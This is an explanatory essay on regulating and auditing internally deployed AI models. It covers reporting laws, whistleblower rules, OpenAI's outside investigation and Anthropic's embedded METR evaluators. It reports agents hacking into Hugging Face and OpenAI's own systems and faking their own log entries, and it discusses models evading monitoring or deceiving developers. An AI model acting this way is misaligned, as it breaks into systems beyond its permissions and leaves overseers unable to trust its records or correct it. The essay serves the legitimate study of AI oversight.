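Suppose an internal model can run training experiments for three days without supervision. Someone assessing the danger would want its scores on research tasks, a list of the systems it can change and a sample of its logs. A rival who saw this material could tell from the scores that a much stronger product was probably coming, and from the list which parts of training the laboratory had automated. The rival could also see the experiments themselves in the logs.

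Charnock and colleagues point out less obvious risks. If a laboratory published the share of its computing power that goes to internal models, a rival might infer that a large training run had begun, or hurry to automate its own research. A detailed account of the monitoring software could help an intruder, or the monitored model itself, get past it.

### What companies must report before a release

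California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act now apply to at least some models that a company hasn't released. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show how they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these rules as they stood in January 2026.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
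|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Who reports | Companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, defined much as in California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| What they report about internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | A summary of risks every three months | How they have used a model, including to develop other models |
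| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What they may leave out of public documents | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details | Much the same | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
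| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the risk of serious incidents | None in the act | For people who report breaches of the AI Act |

In California, a company that removes a trade secret from a published document, such as its safety framework, must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years. Companies send the quarterly summaries to the state in confidence, and California exempts them from public-records requests, so a company has less reason to leave things out. But the state doesn't receive the test results behind the summaries, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either state's law that provides for independent verification of them.

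It is unclear whether California law would have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in. The law defines a critical safety incident to include deaths and injuries after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was of hacking rather than deception, so that exception might not apply. The company would still be the first to judge whether the behaviour was serious enough.

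A worried employee could report the incident instead, but California's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks. A training engineer who came across an alarming log might have to rely on the state's general protection for people who report illegal conduct.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee reporting a suspected violation could therefore give officials an agent log that contains a training recipe. The Act doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, or reports of dangerous model behavior when no violation of law is suspected.

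### Whether the EU Act covers a model that stays inside

The EU extended its general whistleblower protection to the AI Act in August 2026. That helps an employee only if the Act covers the model she is worried about. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out both sides of the dispute over whether the Act covers models used only internally. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a system and a model.

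The Act applies to any company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, including for its own use. A system is a model together with the software and tools that let it act. A research agent that staff use in a Paris office seems to fit this description.

But the duty to assess systemic risk falls on model providers, and the Act applies to a general-purpose model only once its provider has placed it on the market. It also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. On a plain reading, a model that a company never offers to anyone has not been placed on the market.

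Pistillo's best answer comes from recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An agent can't do much research without tools, so nearly every useful research model would be part of such a system. Excluding these models would also mean, oddly, that the Act covered narrow internal tools but not the most capable internal models.

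However, the same recital excludes models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory could argue that this exclusion covers its research agent. Regulators could reply that an agent that writes the training code for the next commercial model is essential to that product. That argument is fairly convincing, but it is weaker for an agent that explores ideas nobody may ever use.

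A separate exemption covers systems and models developed and used only for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law. That law treats controlled laboratory work on less than a tonne of a substance a year differently from research aimed at developing a product or scaling up its production. By analogy, a small model that safety researchers deliberately train to misbehave would be exempt, while an agent that improves a commercial training process would not. The comparison is sensible, but a court would have to decide what the equivalent of the one-tonne limit is for AI.

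A company might also keep the system out of Europe. The Act can still apply to a system run in California if people use its output in the EU, which could include research results sent to colleagues in Paris. A laboratory that kept both the system and its results from staff in the EU would have a better case for staying outside the Act.

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers models used only internally, but concludes that the Act could cover most internal use once a company puts a system into service. Even then, EU officials might learn little about these systems. As Kwon and Casper read the rules, a company must submit a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market, while the main document about its internal systems is its general safety framework.

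### What a quarterly summary can miss

The American state laws mention internal use explicitly, which avoids the European argument. But some of the duties they impose depend on whether a company "extensively" uses a model internally, and neither law defines that word.

Developers also change internal models without issuing the fixed versions that customers expect. An agent might get a shared memory in January, permission to launch training runs in February and another round of training in March. The state would receive a quarterly summary, but Kwon and Casper found no rule specifying which changes must be reported sooner.

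Officials can't ask about a model they don't know exists. Users, journalists and researchers report problems with released models, but they never see internal ones. New York's register will list developers but not their internal models. A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they could enforce this only against systems a company had released.

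Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. They would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

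A company could answer most of these without exposing a method. If experts reviewed 60% of the changes, publishing that figure would help outsiders judge oversight without helping anyone build a model. The question about abilities is harder, because a truthful answer might reveal that the internal model has become very good at making training cheaper. In such cases, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. For some facts, such as a model's family, they think a short delay before publication would be enough.

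Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find companies' answers hard to verify, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a false statement would stay on the record. This seems optimistic for a company in a close race. Such a company might also avoid having to lie by not looking closely at practices it would have to report on, a danger that Charnock and colleagues also raise.

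### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let outsiders examine the records directly. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

OpenAI first planned for Wijk and colleagues to spend two days on its premises at the end of July. They began with about 80 agent transcripts and part of the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board. OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August and two more on 15 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted, and had questioned nine researchers in some depth.

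They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on its staff to retrieve what they asked for. They also couldn't test the internal research model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The two sides had agreed on seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover the message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also left out OpenAI's safeguards, its plans for improving them, and whether the research model had helped produce training data for models on sale.

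OpenAI had a lot of control over what the public could read. Under their agreement, the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, how long the transcripts were, and how often the agents' computing environments restarted. In some agents' names, "[big]" replaces a sensitive detail. The investigators may also have rounded the counts behind one chart in a way they deliberately don't describe.

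One protection for readers was that the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't acknowledge. They stated that OpenAI hadn't.

Between 1 and 21 August, Wijk and colleagues sent OpenAI six versions of their report. OpenAI commented on tone and emphasis as well as secrets, and the investigators made some changes in response. They admit that they also had future access in mind, because companies might stop inviting outsiders if the experience went badly. They stand by their conclusions, but they would again need OpenAI's invitation to investigate the next incident.

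### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside the company continuously instead of arriving after an incident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in an essay in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to do something similar.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

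METR comes closer to passing it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone at the top. In the lowest tier, groups such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission.

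METR's right to publish is stronger at Anthropic than it was at OpenAI. Anthropic can't veto a report and can demand redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as things Anthropic can ask METR to remove. Infobae describes the same three as things employees may not share with METR at all. The difference matters because METR could take account of an architectural secret it had seen, even if it couldn't publish it.

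METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research came out three weeks later, and Anthropic had redacted some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers, which is broader than the three categories. The full list of categories may be longer, or the assessment may have run under older terms, since METR had been working on it for months. thezvi points out that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers would want that analysis to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

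After reading her colleagues' report, Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Outsiders can compare the report's public conclusion with the policy, but they can't check the redacted findings behind that conclusion.

Six people also can't read everything, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He notes that large banks, which Anthropic offers as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic and hoped that other companies would follow. The two views are compatible because even a team that is too small can be a great improvement on having none.

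The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have external auditors, but the accord has no legal force. Tom's Guide notes that companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they can publish.

Anthropic has done the most to keep these promises. By December 2026, METR had researchers inside the company and had published its assessment. As of the October coverage, OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators but not yet brought them in. No audit under the accord appears to be public.

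### Leaks through evaluators, and risks that stay hidden

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the problem for RUSI, a British defence think tank, in *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI*. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* reports their central finding that the evaluations meant to catch dangerous abilities have a serious security problem. Access varies enormously between companies and countries. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* adds that the field has no shared working definition of access, risk or suitable safeguards.

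attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic gave a contractor access, which unauthorised users exploited in April 2026 to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The report doesn't describe the contractor as an evaluator, and the users reached a model rather than research notes, but an evaluator's account could be exploited in the same way.

An evaluator who visits several laboratories learns secrets from each of them. In 2026, METR worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. It also tested the most capable internal models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for a joint risk report. A METR researcher might therefore be a more valuable target for spies than an Anthropic engineer.

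If each insider has a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking, as in the earlier calculation, adding six evaluators to 50 insiders raises the chance of at least one leak from 4.9% to 5.4%. The increase is small, but it would be larger if a spy targeted the evaluators.

The OpenAI investigation supports part of the developers' case. OpenAI's redactions concern how it trained a model, how its test machines behave and how long its agents run, so the transcripts clearly contained information a competitor could use. But only three outsiders saw the transcripts, on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI checked the text before publication. Wijk and colleagues' account gives no sign that their visits caused a leak.

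The evaluators argue that secrecy can conceal a danger even when a company doesn't intend it to, such as when staff choose which records to show. On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues picked messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts it had supplied covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

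OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, a reasonable method that missed most of the activity. For the third visit, it supplied every transcript that matched a simple search for the message board. The investigators could then trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to an agent in the set. They learned only on that visit that agents had successfully faked some of their own log entries. If the work had ended after the planned two days, the public would probably not have learned about the faked entries from the investigators.

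Some standard security advice fits this case poorly. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, to as little data as possible, for a limited time. Taken strictly, those principles could have limited the investigators to their first 285 transcripts. Hurel and colleagues also say that security concerns shouldn't stop safety-critical evaluations. The two recommendations conflict here because an evaluator often can't know which records are necessary before seeing the others.

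It is harder to judge whether the remaining redactions conceal a risk. OpenAI removed some details of the model's training, among other things, and other models it trained similarly might behave the same way. Wijk and colleagues didn't consider the removed material important to their conclusions. But the agreed questions didn't include how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigation couldn't have settled whether other models might share it, even without the redactions.

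### Checking a claim without publishing the method

Suppose a laboratory claims that its staff reviewed 90% of the changes that agents made to its training code last quarter. That percentage isn't a research secret, even though the changes themselves are.

The laboratory could put the figure in a confidential report to the government. Competitors would learn nothing unless the government leaked the report, and officials could order an inquiry if the figure fell. But an emergency-services office can't tell from a summary whether the 90% figure is true. It could ask for the code, but it would then need specialists to read it and defences strong enough that the government's copy wasn't easier to steal than the laboratory's.

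An evaluator could instead read the code in a secure room at the laboratory and take no copies away. The OpenAI visits worked roughly like this, but Wijk and colleagues did much of their writing elsewhere, where they couldn't check the transcripts. For example, they couldn't confirm whether an agent that seemed ready to sacrifice its own run for the others had gone through with the plan. A secure room works better if the evaluator can return to it until the report is finished.

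Vetted evaluators who stay for months can notice things a visitor would miss. They might see that reviews which took an hour in June took two minutes in October, although staff still recorded them as reviews. They also learn far more secrets than a visitor, and may grow reluctant to criticise people they work beside. Paying them from an independent fund would remove one source of pressure.

The most efficient way to verify a numerical claim is probably to check the summary against a random sample of the full records. If the laboratory's true review rate were 80%, a random sample of 200 changes should contain about 160 reviewed ones. The chance of finding at least 180, the number expected at a 90% rate, would be below 0.1%. The evaluator may not need to read the code, because the reviewer's name, the time spent and the comments could be enough to confirm each review.

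This works only if the evaluator chooses the sample and the records are complete. An agent that can make changes without logging them would escape the check. To check for missing records, the evaluator could trace randomly chosen lines of the finished code back to recorded changes, much as Wijk and colleagues traced messages back to transcripts. Sampling is also likely to miss rare events. If one change in 10,000 is sabotage, a sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including it.

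The evaluator could then publish the result without the code. This protects the secret well, but the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement, as it does with METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is accelerating. A second evaluator who read the full version could say whether the evidence supported the conclusion. The company could also agree in advance to publish the withheld evidence after a year or two, when competitors would probably have discovered much of it themselves.
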